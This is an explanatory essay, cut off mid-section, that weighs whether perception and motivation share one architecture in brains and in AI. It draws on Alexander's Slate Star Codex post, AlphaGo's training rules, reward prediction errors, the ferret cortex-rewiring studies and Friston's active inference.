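# Do Motivation and Perception Share One Architecture? The Biologist's and the Engineer's Arguments in Brains and AI

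## The question, its origin and the terms needed to discuss it

Perception is the inference of what is there from sensory or other input. Motivation is whatever makes a system favour some outcomes over others and act to bring them about. Brains do both, and by 2016 artificial neural networks were starting to match people at perceptual tasks such as recognising speech and faces. On 30 October of that year, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked what this progress implied about the rest of the mind in *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pictured advanced AI as a strategic agent maximising a programmed goal. The more general question is how much engineers would have to add to a system that perceives as well as a person to give it motivation too.

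Alexander warned at the top of the post that he knew nothing about the subject and was speculating, and he should be taken at his word. The post is useful because it splits the question clearly, but it is much less useful as evidence.

### The engineer and the biologist

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. In an image recogniser, the low layers come to respond to edges, the middle ones to shapes and the top ones to whole objects. The network learns these detectors without anyone writing them by hand. Engineers show it a labelled picture, compare its output with the label, and let an algorithm adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap. They repeat this many times. The training signal is the quantity that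 learning raises or lowers, which for an image recogniser is the gap between output and label.

Alexander attributed one answer to an engineer and the opposite answer to a biologist. For the engineer, recognition is one tool among many. Automated theorem-provers were an achievement, but a theorem-prover does not want theorems, and a general AI would still need something else that wanted them and had a use for them. The same is true of a network that recognises dogs. Alexander's example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only aim is to make more paperclips. It might well use a neural network to spot paperclips, but its desire for them would come from "some novel architecture", which he guessed would look "more like normal programming". This is the separate-architecture view, which holds that agency, meaning pursuing goals over time by choosing actions and adjusting them as circumstances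 change, needs components or a design that a perceiving system lacks.

The biologist starts from the brain. Its cells are much alike and do similar work across regions, and it evolved in very small steps. The structures behind human motivation do not look very different from those behind perception, and the two probably have a common ancestor. So if the easiest way to build a perceiver is a network resembling the brain's sensory cortex, a slightly altered network should produce a motivational system resembling the brain's. Alexander, who leaned this way, wrote that the sort of systems that handle perception in some areas can, "with a few tweaks", handle cognition and motivation in others. He expected the resulting system to have a loose mixture of desires, as people do, and to be fairly bad at maximising anything. This is the shared-machinery view, that perception and motivation run on the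 same kind of parts and algorithms, so engineers or evolution can adapt one into the other.

He supported it partly with anatomy and partly with psychology. A grey figure looks white against a dark ground, and a mediocre option looks good next to worse ones. He took such parallels as a sign that seeing and choosing rely on similar machinery. This is weak evidence, since any system that measures things relative to their surroundings would show both effects, whatever its design. He also conceded that some sensory and motivational centres diverged early in the history of vertebrates, or even before, which is a larger concession than he acknowledged. His motivational example was the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that regulates hunger and thirst, among other things.

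The biologist's inference also depends on a condition, which Alexander did state. We can learn about human motivation from a network that matches human sensory cortex only if the match is not a coincidence and the network does what the cortex does for the same reasons. A sports car can match a cheetah's speed, for example, but it does so by different means, so studying its gearbox would not teach us about the cheetah's muscles.

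A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post, a researcher signing as jonlong, doubted that anyone had shown this. Jonlong wrote that designers settle the details of a network by experimenting with data, and that the usual points of resemblance apply to many other systems. Decision trees, which classify things by a branching series of tests, also have nodes in layers and sort the world into hierarchies, yet no one likens them to the cortex. Jonlong still broadly accepted Alexander's conclusion, reasoning that any system that robustly solves perception and action will rest on the same principles, whether or not it copies biology. That seems a better argument than the resemblance between cells and units, but it assumes that perception and action have principles in common, which the engineer would want to see shown.

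### Four things that can be the same

Some of this disagreement is about the word "architecture". Strictly, a system's architecture is its parts and how they connect, as distinct from what it has learned and what its makers trained it to do. In practice people who say that perception and motivation have the same architecture may mean any of four things:

- The same components: the same kinds of brain cell, or the same artificial units.
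- The same wiring: the components connect in the same pattern, with the same layers feeding one another in the same order.
- The same learning rule: experience changes the connections by the same procedure.
- The same source of the training signal: one and the same thing computes the quantity that learning raises or lowers.

Shared components are the weakest evidence of a shared architecture, since a pocket calculator and a games console both run on transistors. Shared wiring and a shared learning rule are more substantial claims, but two people can accept all three and still disagree about where the training signal comes from.

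Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, described such a pair of positions a few months before Alexander wrote. Both positions concern the cost function, the formula that scores how badly a network is doing and so provides its training signal. On one hypothesis, every area of the cortex runs the same learning algorithm with the same built-in cost function, such as prediction error, and areas come to do different jobs only because they receive different data. The alternative they proposed keeps the common algorithm but gives each area its own cost function, as a kind of extra input. Someone who examined a patch of cortex and its learning rule might be unable to tell which hypothesis was right, because the two differ in what the patch receives from elsewhere.

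They expected such a division because it could let a brain evolve faster. An improvement to a common algorithm helps the whole cortex at once, while a change to one area's cost function can improve that area without affecting the others. They presented this as a hypothesis and left its biological basis open. They also observed, less disputably, that people label the data for an image recogniser, but no one labels a brain's data, so the brain must generate its error signals internally. For example, they suggested that an area that will recognise faces might first learn from a crude inborn detector for two dots above a line, and later from error signals sent by areas that deal with social reward.

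AI offers a cleaner case because engineers can change only the signal and hold the other three things fixed. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a number that scores what happened (the reward), and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose its next action.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that was the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go, had a policy in the form of a neural network. The network took in the board as a 19 × 19 image and gave a probability for every legal move. As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, they trained it in two stages. In the first it learned from 30 million positions to predict what human experts had played, and it reached 57.0% accuracy on positions held back for testing.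 For the second stage they took a network of identical structure, started it from the weights the first had learned, and had it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the game ended, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two rules for changing the weights were these:

- Prediction: change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights)
- Reinforcement: change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights) × z

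Here s is the position, a is the move, p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to that move, and z is the result of the game. The derivative gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more likely. Under the prediction rule, a is the expert's move, and training always makes it more likely. Under the reinforcement rule, a is the network's own move, and z sets the direction of the change, so the move becomes more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only learned to predict. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The previous best network trained on prediction alone had won 11% against Pachi.

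Both of Alexander's characters could claim this result. The components and wiring did not change, and the learning rule changed by only one factor, which supports the biologist. But that factor came from a scorer that applies the rules of Go, which is the ordinary programming the engineer expected to find. This is also an easy case for the biologist, because a network that predicts moves already outputs moves, while a network that recognises dogs would first have to acquire some actions.

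The scorer supplied the training signal but was never part of the policy network, which could play without it once training was over. An animal keeps learning all its life, so its scorer has to be part of the animal, with its own wiring. Someone who says that wanting needs a separate architecture may mean this part.

### Two subtractions

The same issue appears in two formulas. A sensory prediction error is the sensory input minus the system's prediction. If the system predicted a brightness of 0.7 and the eye detects 0.5, the error is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and learning adjusts the system so that its next prediction is closer.

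In 2026 Alexander returned to the comparison of brains with AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He drew on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and learns from its errors, and called it a close though inexact analogue of how language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The best way to predict what happens when a tiger appears is to know about tigers, so a learner that keeps reducing its prediction errors ends up with a world model, a learned representation of how things are and how they change. Alexander included the tiger's roar and the pain of its bite among the sense data to be predicted, but predicting the bite, even perfectly, does not by itself give a system a reason to run. He assigned survival and reproduction to evolution, the outer process that designed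 the learning algorithm, and said little about how evolution gives an individual its wants.

A reward prediction error concerns how well things are going. In its simplest form, as LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* gives it, it is the reward received minus the reward expected. A fuller version allows for rewards that are still to come:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

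The reward at this step is r. V is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from a given situation, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Suppose a rat hears a click that often comes before food. No food has arrived yet, so r = 0, but the rat's estimate rises from V(now) = 4 to V(next) = 6. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, which is positive because the rat's prospects are better than it had estimated. A learner that corrects half the error each time would raise its estimate for the earlier situation from 4 to 4.7. Over repeated trials, if the 6 held steady, that estimate would settle at 5.4 and the error would be zero. In the 1990s, as Starkweather and Uchida recount, experimenters found that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain corresponded closely to this error.

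Both errors are differences, and both shrink as predictions improve. The learner also uses the sign of the reward error to decide whether to repeat what it just did. A brightness 0.2 below the prediction is no worse than one 0.2 above it, whereas a reward 1.4 higher than expected is worth seeking again.

The terms also have different origins. The brightness comes from the world through the eye, while the two Vs are the learner's own estimates. To form them, the learner has to perceive what situation it is in. Alexander's example was a dog that gets a treat for barking on command and must work out whether the treat was for barking at that word, for barking at all or for standing in the right place. The biologist has a good case on this part of the formula. The case is weaker for the reward r. If r were zero at every step, each V would have to equal 0.9 times the one after it, and the only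 stable set of estimates that satisfies this is zero everywhere. The 6 in the example would shrink to zero, so it depends on some r having been nonzero.

Reinforcement learning theory does not specify where the reward r comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, noted that its algorithms work the same way whatever the source, provided that rewards stay within bounds. They considered this both a strength, since one theory can cover hunger and addictive drugs, and a weakness. They called the usual diagram, in which reward reaches the agent from its environment, seriously misleading about animals. Food is outside the animal, but the signal that scores food as good arises inside it, in systems that evolution hard-wired because they helped its ancestors reproduce.

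They then had a computer search for the rewards that evolution might favour. A simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that all used the same learning algorithm. The best function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so thirst carried its own small penalty. Every function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst, but some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that fitness suffered. Agents with the same parts and the same learning rule could therefore do well or badly depending on what supplied r.

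The researchers still chose the fitness measure in that experiment, so the search moved the question back a step without answering it. *Re-biologizing RL* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that evolution is necessary but not sufficient for any account of agency in reinforcement learning. Two of Alexander's first readers had already raised the same problem. Robert L asked where Alexander's AIs were supposed to get their motivation, and whether it came automatically with intelligence or someone had to program it in. Another, owengray, compared inborn social instincts to training data preinstalled in people, which no one could give to a machine because no one has access to it.

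The biologist expects the brain to compute r with more of the same tissue, lightly altered, while the engineer expects a different kind of part. Alternatively, r may be only another prediction, in which case there would be no separate source to look for.

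## The case for shared machinery: similar cells, reused by evolution

The biologist's case starts with the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain. It has six layers of cells, and at first glance a patch that handles sight looks much like one that handles touch, movement or planning. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole sheet repeats one basic circuit, and that areas do different jobs mainly because they connect to different things. If he was right, understanding how the cortex handles sight would explain much of how it handles planning, and perhaps motivation. The extension to motivation is doubtful, and most of the evidence doesn't cover it.

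### One circuit, repeated

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) turned Mountcastle's idea into a theory of the whole brain. He argued that the brain learns every significant mental algorithm it uses, and that evolution supplies only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He was opposing a view associated with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which the mind is a collection of specialised programs that each evolved to solve one problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

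His best argument is that the genome can't specify each connection separately in a large brain. It can do so in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but a person's primary visual cortex alone has about 200 million, so the genome has to describe a module and a way of repeating it. The size of an area therefore doesn't indicate how complicated its instructions are. This is convincing, but it shows only that the genome needs compact instructions, and instructions for thirty different kinds of module would also be far shorter than a list of connections.

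A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to specific regions can cause specific disabilities, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell correctly answered that damage to hardware also damages any software it has learned to run, so face blindness fits both theories. The regular placement of the areas is harder for his theory to explain. It may partly reflect the fact that fibres from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in every brain, but genes also play a part. Sur (2015) reports in *Cortical Development* that some genes are more active in one cortical area than another even before those fibres are thought to arrive.

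The finished areas also differ. Sur, a neuroscientist at MIT, lists distinct connections, cell types and molecules, and notes that the primary visual cortex of primates has twice the neuron density of other areas. A review, *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, describes a sequence of development that partly reconciles these differences with Mountcastle's view. The cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of signalling molecules then divide it into regions, and neural activity helps shape the structures specific to each. So cortical areas look like variations on one plan. That is enough to support Alexander's biologist, who claimed only that brain cells are "more or less similar", but it falls short of Cannell's general-purpose module.

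Philkidd, a reader of the original Slate Star Codex post, disputed the other half of the comparison, that the cortex resembles artificial networks. Philkidd argued that image recognisers resemble only the visual cortex, the simplest part, because in both the signals run mostly one way, from simple features to complex ones. Other parts of the cortex have extensive feedback, which makes them much harder to understand and imitate. Cannell, however, describes connections between cortical areas as running in both directions, with most of them carrying feedback. If Cannell is right, the image recognisers of 2016 did not fully match even the visual cortex. Another reader, soren, replied to philkidd that engineers already used many networks with feedback, though mostly for sequences rather than still pictures.

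Cannell's company, Vast.ai, marked the essay's tenth anniversary with *A Decade Later* (2025), which presents the progress of deep learning since 2015 as support for his view. That progress shows that a general learning method can do a great deal with enough data, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain works by such a method. A company's tribute to its founder is also unlikely to present the objections to his view.

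### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If the cortex is general-purpose, a patch that normally handles one sense should be able to handle another. A group at MIT tested this on ferrets. Cannell credits Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* (2004) with spreading the result among AI researchers as evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm.

Signals from the eye and ear normally reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) sent visual signals down the auditory route in ferrets. They operated one day after birth, when the brain is still very immature. They cut the auditory relay off from its normal input and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives fibres from the eye. Fibres from the retina then grew into the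 auditory relay, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its usual connections.

Once the ferrets were adults, the team showed them striped patterns at various angles. Many cells in a normal visual cortex respond best to lines at one angle, and so did cells in the rewired auditory cortex. The researchers recorded from 42 cells there and 48 in normal visual cortex. The two groups were equally selective for angle, and both fired about 14 spikes a second on average. In two ordinary ferrets, the auditory cortex showed no visual response.

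The layout of the cells resembled normal visual cortex less closely. In normal visual cortex, cells that prefer similar angles sit together, and the groups meet at points called pinwheels, around which the preferred angle rotates. The rewired cortex had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its groups were larger and less regularly spaced. A tracer injected at one point to show long-range connections within the cortex revealed an average of 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in rewired cortex were bigger than those in visual cortex and smaller than those in auditory cortex. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur called the result "less graceful organization" and said that the environment does not write on a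 blank slate.

Some of that shortfall may be due to unusual input rather than the tissue itself, because most of the fibres that reached the auditory relay came from a different class of retinal cell than those that supply the visual cortex. The sample was also small, with six rewired animals, four of which supplied the maps.

Cells that respond to stripes do not prove that the animal sees stripes. A Georgia State University page about the work describes an older view that each sensory area produces one kind of sensation. On this view, pressing gently on a closed eyelid produces flashes of light because anything that activates the visual system feels like light, and anything that activates the auditory cortex should likewise feel like sound. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in ferrets by rewiring only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go one way for a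 reward after a light and the other way after a sound. When they then showed the ferrets lights that only the rewired pathway could pick up, the ferrets responded as they had been trained to respond to light.

The researchers confirmed that the ferrets' responses to light depended on the rewired auditory cortex by destroying parts of the brain. Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation* that destroying the ordinary visual relay made no significant difference to these responses. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely abolished them but left the ferrets' response to sound intact.

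Makin and Krakauer nonetheless doubt that the cortex ever takes on a truly new function. They accept that auditory tissue drove visual behaviour in the experiment, but argue that detecting a light is a generic task that does not require the map of angles that made the rewired tissue look visual. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though with poorer acuity than normal. This takes more than detecting a light, but it still does not require the map. The original researchers had offered the equally modest explanation that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

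Either reading is compatible with the biologist's argument. If the tissue learned a new function, that favours Cannell. If it was already performing an operation that both sight and hearing need, that is close to what Mountcastle proposed. But sight and hearing are both senses, so the experiment doesn't show that motivation uses the same machinery. A rewired ferret chose a side because it wanted the reward, and the surgeons had not altered whatever made it want one.

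Experiments reviewed by Sur, in which researchers transplanted pieces of embryonic rat cortex from one place to another, bear more directly on the question. Twelve days after conception, tissue from the limbic cortex, which is involved in emotion and memory, could take on the inputs and some of the molecules of the touch area when moved there. More strikingly, tissue of the same age from the back of the cortex, which normally handles vision, could grow connections to the spinal cord when moved to the front, as the frontal tissue around it did. Tissue moved two days later had lost this ability and sent its connections to a visual centre in the midbrain instead.

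So tissue that would normally become visual cortex can acquire the wiring for controlling movement, which is roughly what the biologist's argument requires. But a connection to the spinal cord only provides a way to move, without any motivation to do so. The two-day window also shows how early the areas' fates are set. Because the embryonic tissue could still become either kind, the result is better evidence for a common starting point than for what adult visual cortex could do with "a few tweaks".

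### What evolution had time to build

Alexander's post also argues from ancestry. He wrote that nearly all the cortex that fish had seems to have been sensory, so the human frontal lobe, which people tend to regard as the seat of planning and will, probably evolved from sensory tissue. Further back, a worm with a couple of hundred neurons already interpreted the touch of its bristles. He added that sensory and emotional parts are mixed at every level of the brain. For instance, the colliculi are primitive but handle sensation, while parts of the much newer cortex belong to the limbic system.

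We can't infer from a common origin how far two things have since diverged. Two of the bones in a mammal's middle ear evolved from bones that formed the jaw joint in its reptile-like ancestors, yet hearing and chewing are very different functions. The mixing of areas is also inconclusive, because different kinds of machinery can sit side by side and exchange signals.

A more recent argument is based on how little time evolution had. In online discussions of AI, people usually apply it to deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which psychologists call System 2, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. The human line separated from the chimpanzee line only a few million years ago. That seems too short a time for a new kind of thinking to evolve, and the visible change was a larger brain. The prefrontal areas most active in deliberate thought also consist of ordinary neurons, and macaque monkeys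 have all the areas that anatomists distinguish by cell structure in the human prefrontal cortex. On this view, deliberate reasoning is automatic processing on a larger scale, used in a slightly different way.

This argument is quite good when applied to reasoning, although anatomists' ability to tell those prefrontal areas apart is a little more evidence against a uniform cortex. It is much weaker for motivation, because chimpanzees also get hungry, compete for rank and look after their young, so the motivational machinery was in place long before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The engineer can agree that evolution built no new machinery in the last few million years and still say that it had built this machinery hundreds of millions of years earlier.

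Evolution had little time, which does suggest that human wants are adjustments to ape wants. It could have made them easily, much as Singh, Lewis and Barto altered their simulated agents by changing a few numbers in the reward function. But those agents already had a reward channel that could use the numbers.

Evolution can also give an existing circuit a second function while keeping the first. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in *Neural reuse* (2010) that this is a basic principle of brain organisation. Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in speech, is also active when people prepare movements or watch others make them. Reuse gives the biologist a plausible route from perception to agency. A circuit that compares the brightness of two lights might also come to compare two meals.

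Reuse fits poorly with the idea of a uniform cortex, though. If every patch of cortex could learn any task equally well, the particular combinations of tasks that a region serves would need some other explanation. They make more sense if each region performs a specific operation that several tasks need, in which case the regions are not interchangeable. The evidence from brain scans is also limited. A scan can show that a region is active in two tasks, but each region contains millions of neurons, and the scan does not establish that the same ones are doing the same thing both times.

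### Similar mistakes

Alexander inferred shared machinery from shared errors, an argument that doesn't depend on anatomy. Besides the contrast effects in vision and in choice, he cited the phrase "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME", in which readers tend to miss the repeated word because expectation overrides what is on the page. He attributed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, to the same top-down processing. He thought there were many such pairs, and that motivation was "probably also involved" in the similarity.

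Similar errors in perception and choice can reveal that both use the same formula, but they don't show whether they share machinery. For example, a program might take a number and subtract the average of its neighbours. A brightness of 50 gives +30 if the neighbours are all 20, and −30 if they are all 80. If the numbers instead represent how good some job offers are, an offer worth 50 looks excellent beside offers worth 20 and terrible beside offers worth 80, so the program shows a contrast effect in choice as well. But two separate programs, one for brightness and one for job offers, would make the same errors if they used this formula, even if they were written in different languages and for different computers.

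The same formula could also have evolved more than once, in unrelated circuits, because it is useful. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it has a limited range in which to signal everything from starlight to midday sun, or from a crumb to a feast. Measuring each thing against its surroundings makes good use of that range. Reliance on expectation could also have evolved more than once, since it makes sense for any system with noisy information and little time.

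Shared errors are better evidence of shared machinery when they are arbitrary. A teacher will suspect copying if two pupils misspell a name in the same peculiar way, but will learn very little if both round a number too early, because many pupils do that. Alexander's examples are closer to the early rounding. His case would be stronger if people with unusually strong contrast illusions also showed unusually strong contrast effects in their choices, or if one drug changed both to the same degree, but he cited no such evidence.

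The argument from errors can also work against the biologist. Philkidd pointed out in the same discussion that researchers had made image-recognising networks classify white noise as real objects with high confidence. People do not make that mistake. If similar errors show similar mechanisms, errors this different should count against the similarity between the networks and the visual cortex. The biologist's conclusion about AI depends on that similarity.

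Cannell broadly agrees with Alexander but interprets biases quite differently. He wrote that if the brain learns its mental algorithms, then most cognitive biases come from things people have not had the time, energy or motivation to learn properly. A bias may then reflect a person's education more than the circuits involved, and its resemblance to an illusion would be poor evidence about either.

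### Below the cortex

Most of these arguments concern the cortex. Hunger and thirst depend heavily on the hypothalamus, which lies beneath the cortex and lacks its six layers. Even if every patch of cortex were identical, the hypothalamus might still work differently.

Cannell's own theory allows for a difference between motivation and perception. He defines a universal learning machine by its starting assumptions, its learning algorithm and a separate initial utility function, which scores how good things are. In the brain, he assigns a job similar to the utility function's to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, and to the reward circuits connected with it. He says these learn a great deal but need an innate starting point. An infant is born with basic taste detectors and a simple set of likes and dislikes, which feedback from digestion and general health then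 refines, until some adults enjoy coffee and beer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar division, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises as a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem.

Choosing what to do also involves parts of the brain with their own anatomy. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select one action and hold back others. Cannell compares them to a computer's central processor and notes that all vertebrates have them. Even lampreys do, although the ancestors of these jawless fish separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Their basal ganglia have much the same parts and connections as a mammal's. Only mammals have a neocortex, the tissue on which the biologist's case depends, so the machinery for selecting actions is far older and did not arise by modifying it. The biologist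 can fairly reply that evolution kept the old selector and connected the new cortex to it. That is a kind of reuse, but of a specialised part.

The common root that Alexander proposed for perception and motivation may not exist either. In *The bilaterian forebrain* (2013), Maria Antonietta Tosches and Detlev Arendt compared how the forebrain develops in vertebrates, insects and segmented worms. They argued that the forebrain combines two nervous systems that began on opposite sides of an ancestral animal's body. One sensed the surroundings and released hormones, and the other controlled movement. The two later moved toward each other and became entangled, and in vertebrates the hypothalamus contains the centres descended from both.

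This hypothesis concerns animals that lived more than half a billion years ago, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, it undermines the biologist's family tree but does not give the engineer a better one. The proposed division is between two ways of responding, by hormone and by muscle, so neither ancestral system was a pure perceiver that acquired desires later. Motivation draws on both systems, since a hungry animal releases hormones and also goes looking for food.

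The biologist's case holds that the cortex repeats one circuit, that any patch of it can learn any job, that human planning comes from an enlarged ape cortex, and that cognitive biases are the same kind of error as perceptual illusions. If all these premises are true, engineers who could build a good artificial sensory cortex could also build a planner, a movement controller and an estimator of future reward (the V in the reward prediction error), without a special system for the will. Many human desires, such as wanting a promotion or a tidy kitchen, could be things that this general machinery had learned to value.

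They would still have to supply the reward r from which such learning starts, and perhaps something that does what the basal ganglia do. The brain's version is not easy to copy just because it evolved in small steps, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and tested each step on living animals. The missing part for AlphaGo was a scorer that determined who had won, whereas an animal needs something that can score food, water, injury and company. Cannell estimates that most of the genome's complexity goes into specifying the learning machinery and the reward circuits attached to it.

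## The theory that wanting is a form of predicting

If the reward r were just another prediction, a brain built to predict would already have everything needed for wanting, and the biologist would have no missing part to explain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed this idea into active inference, the most complete theory in which perception and motivation are one process.

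Active inference extends predictive coding by proposing that a brain can reduce prediction error in two ways. It can perceive, revising its prediction to fit the input, or act, moving the body to make the input fit the prediction. Both reduce a single quantity, called free energy, and the theory doesn't treat reward as a separate quantity.

### A body that expects 37 degrees

Suppose a body expects a temperature of 37 °C and its sensors report 35. Call the expectation p, the reading s, and the brain's current belief about its temperature m. For this simple case the free energy is

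F = ½ [(s − m)² / vs + (m − p)² / vp]

The formula squares the gap between reading and belief and the gap between belief and expectation, then divides each square by a variance. The first variance, vs, is small if the sensors are reliable, and the second, vp, is small if the expectation is held confidently. "Expects" is a technical word here, meaning that the brain's model contains the number 37, whether or not anyone is aware of it.

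If both variances are 1, the belief that minimizes F is 36, halfway between the reading and the expectation. Moving from a belief of 37 to 36 halves F from 2 to 1. If the expectation is far more confident, with vp = 0.01, the best belief is about 36.98, and moving to it reduces F only from 2 to 1.98. Perception can therefore remove only about 1% of the error. The rest remains until the reading changes, which means shivering, finding a coat or moving nearer the fire. At a reading of 36, F falls to about 0.5, and at 37 it is zero. A fixed, confident expectation therefore works as a desire, because the brain can remove most of the error only by acting to bring the reading closer to what it expects.

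The general formula, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* sets out, shows why perception can't do the whole job:

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the brain observes, x is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and q(x) is the brain's belief about x. D measures how far that belief is from the best one the evidence allows, and it is never below zero. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is 0.69 for an observation with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Better perception reduces D but does not change the surprise. To reduce the surprise, an animal must get a different observation or change the model that made this one improbable. In the temperature example, the 1.98 left over is (apart from a constant) the surprise of reading 35 in a body that confidently expects 37.

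Friston's followers explain ordinary movement in the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals that muscles and joints would send if the arm were already up, and spinal reflexes contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction. Confidence also determines which goal a person pursues. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark give the example of a hunger striker, whose political expectations are for a time held with more confidence than the body's expectation of food.

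### The dark room

Critics often object that an animal that avoids surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen in it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Friston answered that surprise depends on the animal. In his notation, a dark room has a low H(s), meaning that the sensory signals hardly vary. But the theory concerns H(s|m), which is how improbable the signals are for a particular animal, where m now stands for that animal's whole model of the world. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised, even though they see very little change from one moment to the next. Friston took cave-dwelling animals to be the exception that his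 answer predicts, because evolution has given them models in which darkness is normal. A person in a dark room would get hungry and cold, and a person's model includes neither as a lasting condition.

This explains why the person leaves the room, but it puts the entire explanation into the model. Thornton illustrated the point with imaginary robots that film football matches. Every robot minimises surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of their pictures. One robot finds blobs normal and does nothing. Another finds untextured areas improbable, so it wanders off and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag. A third, which understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. The robots behave differently because someone gave them different probabilities.

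Friston replied that natural selection, or a designer, would keep whichever robot had the lowest average free energy. Clark objected that this selection requires a task to judge the robots by and a period to average over, and he could not see where the theory specified either. He asked which of the many species in a wood, each adapted to it differently, was supposed to be the optimal one. Friston thought that the mathematics did specify the task, which is to keep free energy low over time. He accepted that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently" is a tautology, and said that the theory's value lies in explaining how they do so.

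Clark seems to have the stronger argument. Evolution did give animals their expectations, but saying so restates Singh, Lewis and Barto's view of rewards, with "expectation" in place of "reward". The philosopher Colin Klein adds in a note to *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that lasting a long time is different from being well adapted, because evolution also requires organisms to reproduce. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. We can say that its model expects the river, but only because we already know what salmon do.

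Another reply from Friston's side relies on curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimises its error over the long run will explore, because exploring now makes the world less surprising later. In such models, the agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, which has two parts. Ambiguity is roughly the uncertainty the plan would leave unresolved, and risk is how far its results would fall from the outcomes the agent prefers. An agent with no preferences would still leave the dark room to learn something. But curiosity alone would not make a starving agent prefer a kitchen to a library, so this reply still needs the preferences in the risk term.

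Klein concluded in 2018 that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either conflict with the evidence or are too demanding to compute. He allowed that the free energy principle, the general claim that living things minimise free energy, might avoid the problem if treated as an idealisation. Real organisms could then conform to it while having several kinds of motivational state. Friston similarly likened the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself describe the path of any planet. A principle that general could be true of a brain built to either the biologist's plan or the engineer's.

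Klein also doubts that a brain could work efficiently using only errors. In *Predictive Processing* (2020), an unpublished reply, Klein imagines opening the front door and finding an elephant in the living room. If the higher levels of the brain receive only a signal that their guess was wrong, they have to keep guessing, like a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another and hears "no" each time. That delay matters if a lion is approaching. A more detailed error signal would be quicker, but it would take as much capacity as sending the picture of the elephant. The argument is about efficiency and isn't a proof, and Klein agrees that signalling errors is worthwhile in some places, such as the control of movement.

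### One state or two

If a thermometer doesn't match the temperature of a room, its reading is wrong and should change, but if a thermostat's dial doesn't match, the heating should change the room. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are like the thermometer because they ought to fit the world, while desires are like the dial because the world ought to fit them. On the view named after David Hume, an agent needs both a belief and a desire to act, because a belief alone never moves anyone.

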